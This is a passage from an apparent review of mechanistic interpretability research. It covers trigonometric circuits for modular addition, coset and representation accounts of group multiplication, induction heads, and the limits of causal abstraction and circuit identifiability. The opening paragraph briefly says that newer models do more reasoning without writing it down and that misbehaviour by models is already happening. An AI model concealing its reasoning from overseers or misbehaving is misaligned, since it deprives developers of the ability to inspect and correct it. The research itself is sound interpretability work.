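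Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to decompose whole networks. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. Anthropic's team described a similar shift a year later. Neither shift shows that complete decomposition is impossible. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) justifies Anthropic's shift largely on the grounds that the work is urgent, because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down and the company needs to investigate misbehaviour that is already happening.

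## Few general hypotheses inside a network: modular addition and induction heads

Fitting a new dictionary to each network, or drawing a new graph for each prompt, produces many separate statements. Two cases come closer to meeting Deng's generality criterion: small networks that do modular addition, and the induction heads that language models use to complete repeated text.

Both cases are relevant to the *universality hypothesis*, the idea that different networks develop similar features and circuits. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka point out that if the hypothesis is true, researchers may be able to apply what they learn from toy models to large ones.

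### Adding on a circle

Addition modulo p keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by p. On a 12-hour clock, where p is 12, ten plus three is one. A network trained on this task receives two numbers, a and b, between 0 and p − 1. It gives each possible answer c a score, called a *logit*, and outputs the c with the highest score. Each number is an arbitrary symbol with its own list of adjustable values, its *embedding*, so nothing built into the network indicates that 6 comes after 5.

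Trigonometry offers one way to do the sum. Pick a whole number k, the *frequency*, and let w = 2πk/p. Represent a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), which is a point on a circle at angle wa. Adding p to a turns the point through k full circles and brings it back to where it was, so the wrap-around takes care of itself. Multiplying the values for a and b then gives the angle of the sum:

$$\begin{aligned}\cos(w(a+b)) &= \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)\\ \sin(w(a+b)) &= \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)\end{aligned}$$

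The score for an answer c is

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

Since cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers for each c, the network can store them as weights. If p is prime, the score reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer.

Take p = 7, a = 3 and b = 6, so that the answer is 9 − 7 = 2. With k = 1, the network represents 3 by (−0.90, 0.43) and 6 by (0.62, −0.78). The products give cos(9w) = −0.22 and sin(9w) = 0.97, which is the point for 2. These are the scores for k = 1 and k = 2:

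| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The right answer scores only 0.38 higher than the best wrong answer with one frequency, and 1.60 higher with two. A second frequency matters more when p is larger. If p is 113 and k is 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 is 112, almost a full turn of 113. At k = 35 the same answer scores −0.990, so the two scores nearly cancel when added, which rules it out.

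As an account of a trained network, this algorithm amounts to four hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | What it covers |
|---|---|
| The embeddings are sines and cosines at a few frequencies | All p numbers |
| The network multiplies them to get the sine and cosine of w(a+b) | All pairs of numbers, at each frequency in use |
| The score for c is a weighted sum of cos(w(a+b−c)) | All answers |
| Each neuron works at a single frequency | All neurons |

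One can also claim that all four hold for every network trained on the task. Applying them to a particular network still requires finding out which frequencies it uses and how heavily it weights each one.

### Tests on one network

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found this algorithm in a one-layer transformer trained to add modulo 113. The network had four attention heads and 512 neurons. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It quickly learned the training pairs but got most of the others wrong. It started to answer the unseen pairs correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*.

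Nanda and colleagues examined the trained weights with a *Fourier transform*, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were prominent in the embeddings, and later parts of the network used five of those: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The network has roughly 225,000 weights and produces about 1.4 million scores over all pairs of inputs. The formula with five cosines, each with one fitted coefficient, explained 95% of the variance in those scores.

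For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in activation. Replacing those neurons' activations with the formula's values raised the loss by only 3%. Removing everything from the scores except the components at the five frequencies reduced the loss by 70%, but removing the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines of w(a+b) made the network do worse than random guessing.

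A simplified description rarely outperforms the network it describes. Here it probably did so because the network still contained remnants of memorised answers, which the simplification deleted. During the first 1,400 passes, the network had memorised the training pairs without relying on the five frequencies. Between then and about pass 9,400, it gradually built the trigonometric circuit, with no visible effect on the test pairs, and afterwards it lost most of what it had memorised. The hypotheses are therefore true of these networks only after they have finished learning the task.

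The general hypotheses also do not account for some of the finished network. The single-frequency formula fitted 79 neurons less well than the rest. Two of the four attention heads helped with the multiplication, while the other two mainly made the embeddings larger, and the algorithm does not predict this difference.

### The Clock and the Pizza

The multiplication step seemed least likely to hold as a general law, because it depends on the attention heads, which can multiply by scaling one token's information by a proportion that depends on another token. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) fixed the attention at a constant value, so the heads could only add. The network still learned to add modulo 59 perfectly.

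They concluded that it used a different algorithm, which they named the Pizza, and they called the one described above the Clock. A Pizza network takes the midpoint of the two points on the circle:

$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

The midpoint lies along the line at half the required angle. To double the angle, the network can use the fact that |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and a pair of neurons can compute an absolute value. The score becomes

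$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor makes the network's confidence lower for some sums than for others. In the example with p = 7, the numbers 3 and 6 are almost opposite each other on the circle for k = 1, so their midpoint is near the centre and the factor is only 0.22. For k = 2 they are neighbours and the factor is 0.90. A Pizza network can therefore use one frequency to compensate for a small factor at another.

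Zhong and colleagues isolated one frequency at a time in the network with constant attention. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the network's scores, and the Clock formula about 75%. With only one circle left in its embeddings, the network got 32.8% of sums right. Its accuracy fell to zero for particular values of a − b, as expected from the extra factor. An ordinary transformer treated the same way showed no such dependence on a − b.

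They then mixed constant and ordinary attention in varying proportions. Networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock as the share of ordinary attention rose, and wider networks switched at a higher share. Some networks seemed to run both algorithms at once, at different frequencies.

The choice between Clock and Pizza affects only the multiplication hypothesis. A less famous result in the same paper casts doubt on the hypothesis about embeddings. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers had embeddings that formed circles, and among those with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. The test was strict, so some of the embeddings that failed it may have been close to circular, but Zhong and colleagues also found embeddings shaped like lines and more complicated curves, which they left largely unexplained.

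### A rule for each neuron

Researchers have since looked for a description that covers these variants, usually by starting from single neurons. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler network with 512 neurons and no attention, using p = 23. They found that a neuron's input weights follow a wave, cos(wx + φ), where the *phase* φ is the wave's starting angle. Its output weights follow a wave with the same frequency and exactly twice the phase, cos(wc + 2φ). Among neurons with the same frequency, the phases are spread evenly around the circle and the strengths are similar.

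A short calculation shows why the phase has to double. Suppose the neuron squares its input, which is easier to analyse than ReLU. Then it computes

$$\left[\cos(wa+\varphi)+\cos(wb+\varphi)\right]^2 = 2\cos^2\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left[1+\cos(w(a+b)+2\varphi)\right]$$

and multiplying by the output weight gives its contribution to the score for c:

$$\cos^2\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left[\cos(w(a+b-c)) + 2\cos(wc+2\varphi) + \cos(w(a+b+c)+4\varphi)\right]$$

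The term cos(w(a+b−c)) does not depend on the phase φ, so every neuron of that frequency contributes it with the same sign. The other two terms do depend on φ, and they cancel across the group when the phases are evenly spread, so the group adds correctly even though no single neuron does.

In the example with p = 7, adding up all three possible frequencies gives 1.25 for the right answer, 0.375 for 5 and 6, and −0.5 for everything else. The wrong answers 5 and 6 score higher than the rest because they are the doubles of the two inputs, 6 + 6 and 3 + 3 modulo 7. He and colleagues proved that the doubles stand out this way for every p, and that the right answer always scores highest.

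ReLU can be written as half of x plus half of |x|, and the x term cancels across neurons for the same reason. If this account is right, ReLU should be replaceable by another function with an even part, meaning a part that has the same value at x and −x. He and colleagues tested this by replacing ReLU after training. The network still got every sum right with |x| or x², but with x or x³, which have no even part, its accuracy was about 4%, no better than guessing among 23 answers.

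In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) tested a similar rule on a wider range of networks, with one to four layers and with or without attention. Before the ReLU, the value of nearly every first-layer neuron was close to the sum of one wave in a and one wave in b, both at the same frequency. In the networks without attention, McCracken and colleagues could replace every neuron in every layer with fitted waves and keep perfect accuracy. Fitting the later layers of transformers also required waves in a + b.

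They also worked out how many frequencies a network needs. If it draws m frequencies at random, the right answer beats every other answer by more than a fraction δ of its own score, with probability at least ρ, provided that

$$m > \frac{2\ln p - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}$$

For p = 113, m must be above 3.9 to give an even chance of a 10% lead, so four frequencies are enough. Multiplying p by ten raises the requirement only to six. In the networks that McCracken and colleagues trained, the number of frequencies did grow roughly as the logarithm of p. One exception was a one-layer network without trainable embeddings. It learns all the available frequencies, and they do not know why.

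They call the common algorithm an approximate *Chinese remainder theorem*. According to the exact theorem, a number's remainders on division by 2 and by 3 together determine its remainder on division by 6. In a network, each group of neurons narrows the answer down to an approximate coset, a set of numbers that are close together on the group's circle, and the sets for different frequencies overlap only at the right answer. The definition allows sets of almost any size, so any neuron that follows a wave satisfies it. Most of the predictive content therefore comes from the wave hypothesis. Networks adding modulo 66 did favour frequencies that divide 66 exactly, and this one finding supports the comparison with the theorem.

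The same group, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), then challenged the distinction between Clock and Pizza in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They downloaded the two example networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, the inputs to the neurons of one frequency formed a filled disc, as expected if the network averages two points on a circle. The Clock algorithm would produce only the rim. They found the same result in hundreds of newly trained networks and concluded that the pure Clock does not arise in practice. If a network receives a and b side by side instead of added together, the two circles stay separate in its neurons and form the surface of a doughnut, of which the disc is a flattened version.

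This is good evidence that one rule covers the first layer of all these networks. The networks still differ, since Zhong and colleagues had found that the scores depended on a − b much more strongly in their Pizza example than in their Clock example. The wave hypothesis has survived tests on several architectures, while claims about how a network performs the multiplication hold for narrower types of network.

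### Multiplication and permutations

A hypothesis about addition is more valuable if it extends to other tasks, and *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) extends it to multiplication modulo p. Multiplication had seemed to be a counterexample because networks trained on it appeared to use every frequency at once. The paper attributes this to fitting waves to the numbers in their usual order. The numbers can instead be ordered as powers of a single number. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, which include every number except 0. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add their exponents, 2 and 3, and look up 3⁵, which is 5. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, the network's embeddings contain only a few frequencies, and the network adds the exponents by the algorithm already known for addition.

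The type may extend beyond networks that choose from a list of answers. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same periodic features and trigonometric identities in a network that generates an image of the answer. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) uses the symmetries of several kinds of modular arithmetic to derive the expected shape of the embeddings for each.

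Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed one algorithm for every finite *group*, a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a polygon or the ways of shuffling five cards. In their account, the network assigns each operation a matrix ρ, multiplies the matrices for a and b, and gives c the score

$$\operatorname{tr}\left(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\right)$$

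where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. This sum is largest when the three matrices multiply to the identity, which happens when c is the right answer. For modular addition the matrices are rotations and the score comes to 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so the trigonometric algorithm is a special case.

The proposal was tested on the 120 ways of shuffling five items. Two families of matrices explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's scores, and using only those two families reduced the test loss by 70%.

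Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the same setup and concluded instead that the network never multiplies matrices. Nearly every neuron took only a few distinct values, which matched sets called cosets, such as "all shuffles that put item 5 first". A typical neuron assigns one number to the left shuffle and another to the right one, and the numbers cancel exactly when the combined shuffle puts a certain item in a certain place. There are 25 combinations of item and place, enough to identify any shuffle of five items.

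The two accounts are hard to tell apart from the scores and embeddings. Any function that depends only on which item is in a given place can also be written with one of the two families of matrices that Chughtai and colleagues found, plus a constant. Their fit would therefore look good even if the coset account were correct. The values of single neurons favour the cosets. Stander and colleagues also ran causal experiments on their proposed circuit, but they warn that even on so simple a task it is very hard to be confident about an interpretation. (Whether evidence can ever leave just one explanation standing is a separate question, taken up in the next section.)

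McCracken and colleagues conjecture that approximate cosets will appear in networks trained on any group. Their evidence so far comes from modular addition and shuffles, which are the extreme cases. They have not examined the groups in between.

### Induction heads

Language models contain a mechanism that can be described almost as briefly. An *induction head* is an attention head that continues repeated text. If A was followed by B earlier and A appears again, the head promotes B as the next token. For example, if a passage has mentioned Michael Jordan and the latest word is "Michael", the head promotes "Jordan".

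The mechanism takes two steps. A head in an earlier layer, called a previous-token head, copies information about each token to the position after it, so that the position of "Jordan" now also carries a record of "Michael". The induction head then compares the current token with these records, attends to the position where they match, and copies the token it finds there. If $t_i$ is the token at position i, the rule is

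$$\text{attend from } i \text{ to } j \text{ where } t_{j-1}=t_i,\ \text{then promote } t_j$$

The rule needs two layers because "Jordan" and the second "Michael" share no information at the start, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) cites a proof that a single layer could carry out the rule only if its size grew with the length of the text.

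Two hypotheses, one for each head, therefore cover every possible pair of tokens. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) emphasises that the mechanism does not depend on content and works as well for random tokens as for names. A list of memorised phrases could not generalise in this way.

To find induction heads, researchers repeat a sequence of random tokens and measure each head's average attention from a token in the second half to the token that followed its first occurrence. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counts a head as an induction head if this average is above 0.3. Ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters had between 13 and 15 such heads. Models with a built-in copying component had only 4, though they copied better, so training seems to produce fewer induction heads when another component does the copying.

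*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compared 12 language models and found the strongest induction heads mostly in the early and middle layers. Selecting the top 2% of heads in each model guaranteed that the study would find some, but not that they would be in similar layers.

These scores show where a head attends, but a head could attend there for reasons other than the two-step mechanism. The causal evidence is strongest in small models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes experiments in which removing induction heads from models made only of attention layers impaired *in-context learning*, the ability to pick up a pattern from the prompt. The heads also appeared abruptly during training, just as that ability improved. For large models, the evidence is mainly behavioural and the mechanism is more complicated.

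Some of the complications affect the rule itself. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) finds that the circuit does more than match and count. Suppose "Michael" has occurred three times, followed twice by "Jordan" and once by "Faraday". Counting alone gives "Jordan" a probability of 2/3, "Faraday" 1/3 and every other word zero. A classical way to avoid the zeros is to add a small number to every count. With 1 added and a vocabulary of four words, the probabilities become 3/7 for "Jordan", 2/7 for "Faraday" and 1/7 for each of the other two words. Trained models did something equivalent when the text began with a special start marker. Without the marker, they gave partial weight to imperfect matches. Exact copying is then the limiting case of a broader rule, much as Clock and Pizza networks became variants of one description.

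Other findings divide induction heads into more than one type. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) describes *concept induction heads*, which copy the meaning of a word instead of its tokens. Moving the output of these heads from a Spanish–Italian translation prompt to a Japanese–Chinese one changed which concept the model produced but not the language it used. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* also distinguishes induction heads from *function-vector heads*, which carry information about the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. The strongest heads of the two kinds did not overlap in seven of the 12 models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the others. The boundary is blurred, however, because heads that scored high as one kind tended to score fairly high as the other.

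### What recurs from one network to the next

Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks with the same design, changing only the random starting weights. All four used the trigonometric algorithm, but at mostly different frequencies:

| Run | Frequencies in use |
|---|---|
| Original | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

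The five runs used 17 different frequencies, and only three of those occurred in more than one run. That is about the number expected if each run had drawn its frequencies at random from the 56 available, so a neuron that works at frequency 14 in one network may well have no counterpart in another.

Chughtai and colleagues found the same pattern with other groups. Runs differed in the kinds of matrices the network used, how many it used and the order in which it learned them. They distinguish *strong universality*, where every network learns the same features and circuits, from *weak universality*, where networks share principles but implement them in somewhat arbitrary ways. They take their results as evidence for the weak form and against the strong one. If Stander and colleagues are right about cosets, Chughtai and colleagues identified the wrong shared principle. But the networks Stander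 and colleagues studied were also alike in some ways and different in others. Every one had at least two neurons that tracked whether a shuffle was odd or even, while the circuits for the rest of the task were more diverse.

The choice of frequency may follow its own rule. He et al. analysed training from small random weights, with neurons that square their input. Each neuron starts as a mixture of all frequencies, which grow at different rates. The frequency that starts out strongest, with an output phase closest to twice its input phase, grows fastest and takes over the neuron. One could therefore largely predict each neuron's final frequency from the starting weights. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that this analysis assumes waves are the right way to describe the weights, and tries instead to derive the waves from the statistics of the training data.

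For modular addition, the hypothesis that holds for the widest class of networks is that first-layer neurons combine a wave in *a* with a wave in *b* at one frequency. The doubled phase and the evenly spread phases are well supported for wide networks without attention. How a transformer performs the multiplication depends on its architecture, and the frequencies, their weights and the roles of particular heads have to be fitted to each network. The wave hypothesis has held up in tests beyond the original fit, including interventions on the networks, whereas Deng's law for ion channels did not match the clamp records.

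The match-and-copy rule for induction heads covers all tokens and seems to recur in every ordinary language model that researchers have checked. Researchers cannot tell from the rule how many heads will follow it or which ones, so they still have to run the random-token test on each new model.

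## Can the evidence single out one mechanism?

For networks trained to combine shuffles, the matrix account and the coset account both fitted the scores, and researchers had to look at single neurons to find evidence that favoured one. Hodgkin and Huxley suspected that other equations would have described their data equally well. New experiments helped in both cases. But two explanations might pass every test that a field accepts, however much data anyone collects.

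Statisticians call a model *identifiable* if data could uniquely determine its parameters, given the model's assumptions. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, extend the term to interpretability, calling an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a stated standard of validity. Whether an explanation is identifiable therefore depends on the standard and on which explanations are treated as equivalent.

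### Three sources of ambiguity

A network's weights have symmetries, which are changes that leave its output the same. One is swapping two neurons in a layer along with their incoming and outgoing weights. Another, for ReLU neurons, is doubling a neuron's incoming weights and its constant while halving its outgoing weights, because ReLU(2z) = 2 ReLU(z). Behaviour alone therefore cannot determine the weights. This is mostly harmless, since interpretability researchers can read the weights directly and agree to treat such versions of a network as the same.

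Two algorithms can also give the same output for every input but take different steps. Researchers who agree on the algorithm may still disagree about where it is in the network, because several neurons or directions may each seem to carry the same intermediate value.

*Exclusive or* (XOR) is a small example. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One can compute it as (a or b) and not (a and b), or as (a and not b) or (b and not a). Suppose one network has a hidden neuron for "a or b" and another for "a and b", while a second network has hidden neurons for "a and not b" and "b and not a". Each neuron is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Both networks answer 0, 1, 1 and 0 to the four possible inputs, so no test of inputs and outputs can tell them apart. Setting a hidden neuron to zero can:

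| Neuron set to zero | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a or b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a and b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a and not b | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b and not a | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Only the first network has a neuron whose removal makes the answer to (1, 1) wrong.

Some interventions are less useful for telling the two networks apart. Suppose someone copies a hidden neuron's value from a run on (1, 0) into a run on (1, 1). In the first network, copying "a and b" changes the answer to 1, and copying "a or b" leaves it at 0. In the second, copying "a and not b" changes the answer to 1, and copying the other neuron leaves it at 0. Anyone who didn't already know what the neurons did would see the same pattern in both networks.

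Real activations also take more than two values. If a and b are each 0 or 1, a neuron that computes ReLU(a + b) outputs 0, 1 or 2. It represents "a or b" if we set the threshold between 0 and 1, and "a and b" if we set it between 1 and 2.

### Causal abstraction

*Causal abstraction* is a formal test of whether a network carries out a given algorithm. Roughly, every intervention on the network must have the same effect as the matching intervention on the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as

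$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Run}(N_i)\big) = \mathrm{Run}\big(A_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

Here $N_i$ is the network under intervention i, and $A_{\omega(i)}$ is the algorithm under the matching intervention. Run gives the values of all the variables when the calculation finishes, and τ translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables.

Their main example comes from psychology. A subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. One algorithm checks whether the first pair match, then the second, and compares the results. Geiger and colleagues describe a small network with hand-picked weights that does this. Two of its neurons compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), where x₁ and x₂ are the objects in the first pair. Both neurons are zero exactly when the objects match, so τ can compute from them whether the first pair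 match.

To test this, researchers run the network on a *source* input whose first pair doesn't match, save the two activations, and copy them into a run on a *base* input where both pairs match. Under the algorithm, the answer should change from yes to no. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of such swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own group of neurons. An earlier search for groups of neurons that matched this algorithm's variables failed on a network trained on the task, but rotating the activations first, so that each variable had its own axes, was enough to find a match. *Distributed alignment search* finds such a rotation by gradient descent, adjusting it until swaps along the chosen axes have the effects that the algorithm predicts. The rotation is one kind of *alignment map*,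 a reversible function that converts activations into new variables.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions does not by itself show where each variable is in the network. Showing this requires a stricter version of causal abstraction, in which each variable has its own separate block of the network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) objects that the formal condition is all-or-nothing and so cannot grade partial explanations. The accuracy score partly solves this problem, but a score of 90% could mean that an algorithm is slightly wrong everywhere or completely wrong about one kind of input.

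### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues used networks so small that they could check every candidate explanation. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR perfectly.

They first worked as circuit researchers do, by finding a circuit and then interpreting it. They tried every subnetwork, deleting everything outside it, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they looked for ways to label every neuron with a logic gate that fitted its activations. They found about 536 labellings per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.

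They then worked in the other direction, from algorithm to network. They tried every possible way of assigning the variables of two candidate algorithms to neurons, and kept the assignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. This left 159 assignments, with some for each algorithm.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect assignments from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect assignment, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced these numbers, but going beyond about four gates reduced them no further. In a bigger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

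These totals exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 labellings of one circuit, and two of them differ only in the last neuron, which takes its input from two others, p and q. Its label is "not p" in one and "q and not p" in the other. These labels give different outputs only if p and q are both 0, and under these two labellings none of the four inputs makes that happen. Forcing p and q to 0 might well decide between them, but the labels only had to fit activations from ordinary runs.

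The 159 assignments are stronger evidence, because they had to survive interventions. Even so, some of the algorithms that pass this test are hardly different. For the network with the 24 labellings, four of the 56 XOR formulas tried had a perfect assignment. Two of the four were

$$\neg(a\wedge b)\wedge(a\vee b) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \neg\big((a\wedge b)\vee\neg(a\vee b)\big)$$

where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". These are the same formula with the intermediate values negated, and they use the same neurons. The other two formulas add a redundant step. All four depend on "a or b" and "a and b", and none is (a and not b) or (b and not a). So for this network the interventions did settle which of the two ways of computing XOR was the better description. They didn't settle where "a or b" was, since either of two neurons could carry it.

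### Many circuits in one language model

Researchers can't search a language model exhaustively, but once they have found one explanation, they can look for a second. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, did this for GPT-2 on *indirect object identification*, a task in which the model reads something like "Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a coin to" and should continue with "Anna". They searched for a small set of connections that could do the task alone, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections out of roughly 32,500. Both got every example right, but they shared only 96 connections.

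Chen and colleagues conclude that each circuit is one of many valid realisations, and that the model normally uses all of them. The second conclusion seems doubtful. When they removed only the first circuit, the model still had 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections, but it chose the right name just 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Perhaps the 96 missing connections, which both circuits share, are essential. Or perhaps the second circuit works only when nearly everything else is removed, in which case it shows what the model's parts could do more than what they normally do.

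Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that circuits can differ even when the underlying mechanism is the same. They extracted 75 circuits from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was always to copy a token from earlier in the text, but the tokens ranged from rare to common. The circuits for rare and common tokens differed, but repeated extractions with the same kind of token also produced different circuits, and connections found with one kind of token helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance.

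As a control, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small networks that used two different rules, and the same tests detected the difference. So the tests probably found no difference in the language models because the copying mechanism was the same. The search has to drop some connections that the model could use interchangeably, and small changes in the data affect which ones it drops.

### If the mapping can be anything

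All of these studies assume something about how a network stores its variables, for instance in single neurons or along straight directions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens to causal abstraction without such an assumption. They proved that if the alignment map may be any reversible function, every algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it, given five conditions:

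| Condition | How plausible it is |
|---|---|
| One could list the possible inputs | True of text and of digital images |
| Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer | Almost certain for a transformer with random weights, if one ignores rounding |
| In every layer, some activations would lead to each possible output | Can fail in theory, but seems to hold in practice |
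| The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer | Likely for large networks and reasonable algorithms |
| The network solves the task | True of most networks that anyone would want to explain |

In outline, the proof starts from the fact that every input produces distinct activations, so a sufficiently complicated map can recover the input from them. The map can then compute the algorithm's variables from that input and store them in coordinates of their own. After a swap, the map has to convert the new values back into activations. It can produce activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires, because such activations exist in every layer. The algorithm's steps are in the map, and the network supplies little more than a record of the input and a way of producing the output.

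The condition on activations is important. In the network with neurons for "a or b" and "a and b", the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) both produce the hidden activations (1, 0), so no map, however complicated, could recover "a and not b" from those activations. Losing information in this way rules out some algorithms, but large networks seem to lose very little.

Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn such maps in practice, using the task with two pairs of objects and a three-layer network. With rotations, the match to the expected algorithm got much worse in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the variables were no longer there. With a flexible non-linear map, the match was nearly perfect in every layer. A flexible map also scored over 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

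The experiments on indirect object identification used language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and an algorithm with a single variable, the order of the names. The non-linear map reached perfect accuracy on models with random weights. It could also align the algorithm with the two smallest models, which never learn the task. These experiments go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task.

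Sutter and colleagues do not recommend giving up on causal abstraction. They found that as the 410-million-parameter model learned the task, simpler maps became sufficient, and the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own performance. This seemed to them to favour linear representations, but they could not justify that intuition formally. Their "dilemma" is that linear maps may miss variables that a network stores nonlinearly, while unrestricted maps will find variables whether or not the network uses them.

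### Replies to the theorem

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised this problem earlier, arguing that almost any physical object implements almost any computation if any mapping between the two is allowed. The usual answer was that an implementation must also get causes and counterfactuals right. Geiger and colleagues accept that the theorem undermines this answer, because the mappings it constructs do get the interventions right.

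They reply that a network can be said to implement any algorithm for which a suitable mapping exists, but that not all of these algorithms explain what it does. Suppose a circuit compares two pairs of objects in a single step, and also computes whether the first pair match but never uses the result. Someone could define a new variable that is 1 whenever this unused result agrees with the final answer. That variable always indicates whether the second pair match, so the circuit would count as implementing the algorithm that makes the comparison in separate steps.

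Geiger and colleagues think such a description explains little because it doesn't help predict anything new. If a child really checks each pair and then compares the results, we would expect the child to cope when arrows replace the faces in the second pair, provided the child can tell up from down. A mapping built from the original inputs gives no reason to expect this.

The 2025 experiments by Sutter and colleagues provide some evidence for this reply. A non-linear map trained on some names had low accuracy when tested on others. The theorem guarantees that a mapping exists for a fixed set of inputs, but not that anyone could learn it from a sample. The reply is incomplete, however, because some of the non-linear maps generalised to unseen examples with familiar names.

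Another response is to allow only linear maps, as most researchers already do. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also go wrong. In its thought experiment, a language model uses a direction n to choose between "is" and "are", choosing "are" when n is positive. Someone adds a neuron g that is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones. This neuron has no outgoing weights, so it cannot affect anything. Let n be −0.5 for every singular subject. Then "the man" gives (g, n) = (−1, −0.5) and "the woman" gives (1, −0.5).

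Now swap activations along the diagonal between the two axes, copying from "the woman" into "the man". The difference between the two states is (2, 0), and the part of it that lies along the diagonal is (1, 1). Adding this gives

$$(-1,\,-0.5) + (1,\,1) = (0,\ 0.5)$$

so n becomes positive and the model says "the man are". The swap makes it look as though gender controls the number of the verb, when in fact g only detected the difference and the diagonal passed it on to n. Sutter and colleagues call the result a *parasite feature*.

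When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens, and it seemed sensible to hypothesize that Llama 3.1 8B does the same. A linear map only slightly more flexible than a rotation located a "carry" variable in the model, and copying its value from 18 + 11, which needs no carry, tended to change the answer from 91 to 81. But removing the two directions involved lowered the model's accuracy on such sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Other parts of the model may have compensated, but the model probably wasn't using those directions to carry.

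Researchers can also recognise a parasite feature by its geometry, because the direction that separates the inputs differs from the one that changes the output. For genuine agreement between subject and verb, the two directions largely coincided. High interchange accuracy is not a substitute for checking for parasites, even with a linear map.

### The same rhythm from different conductances

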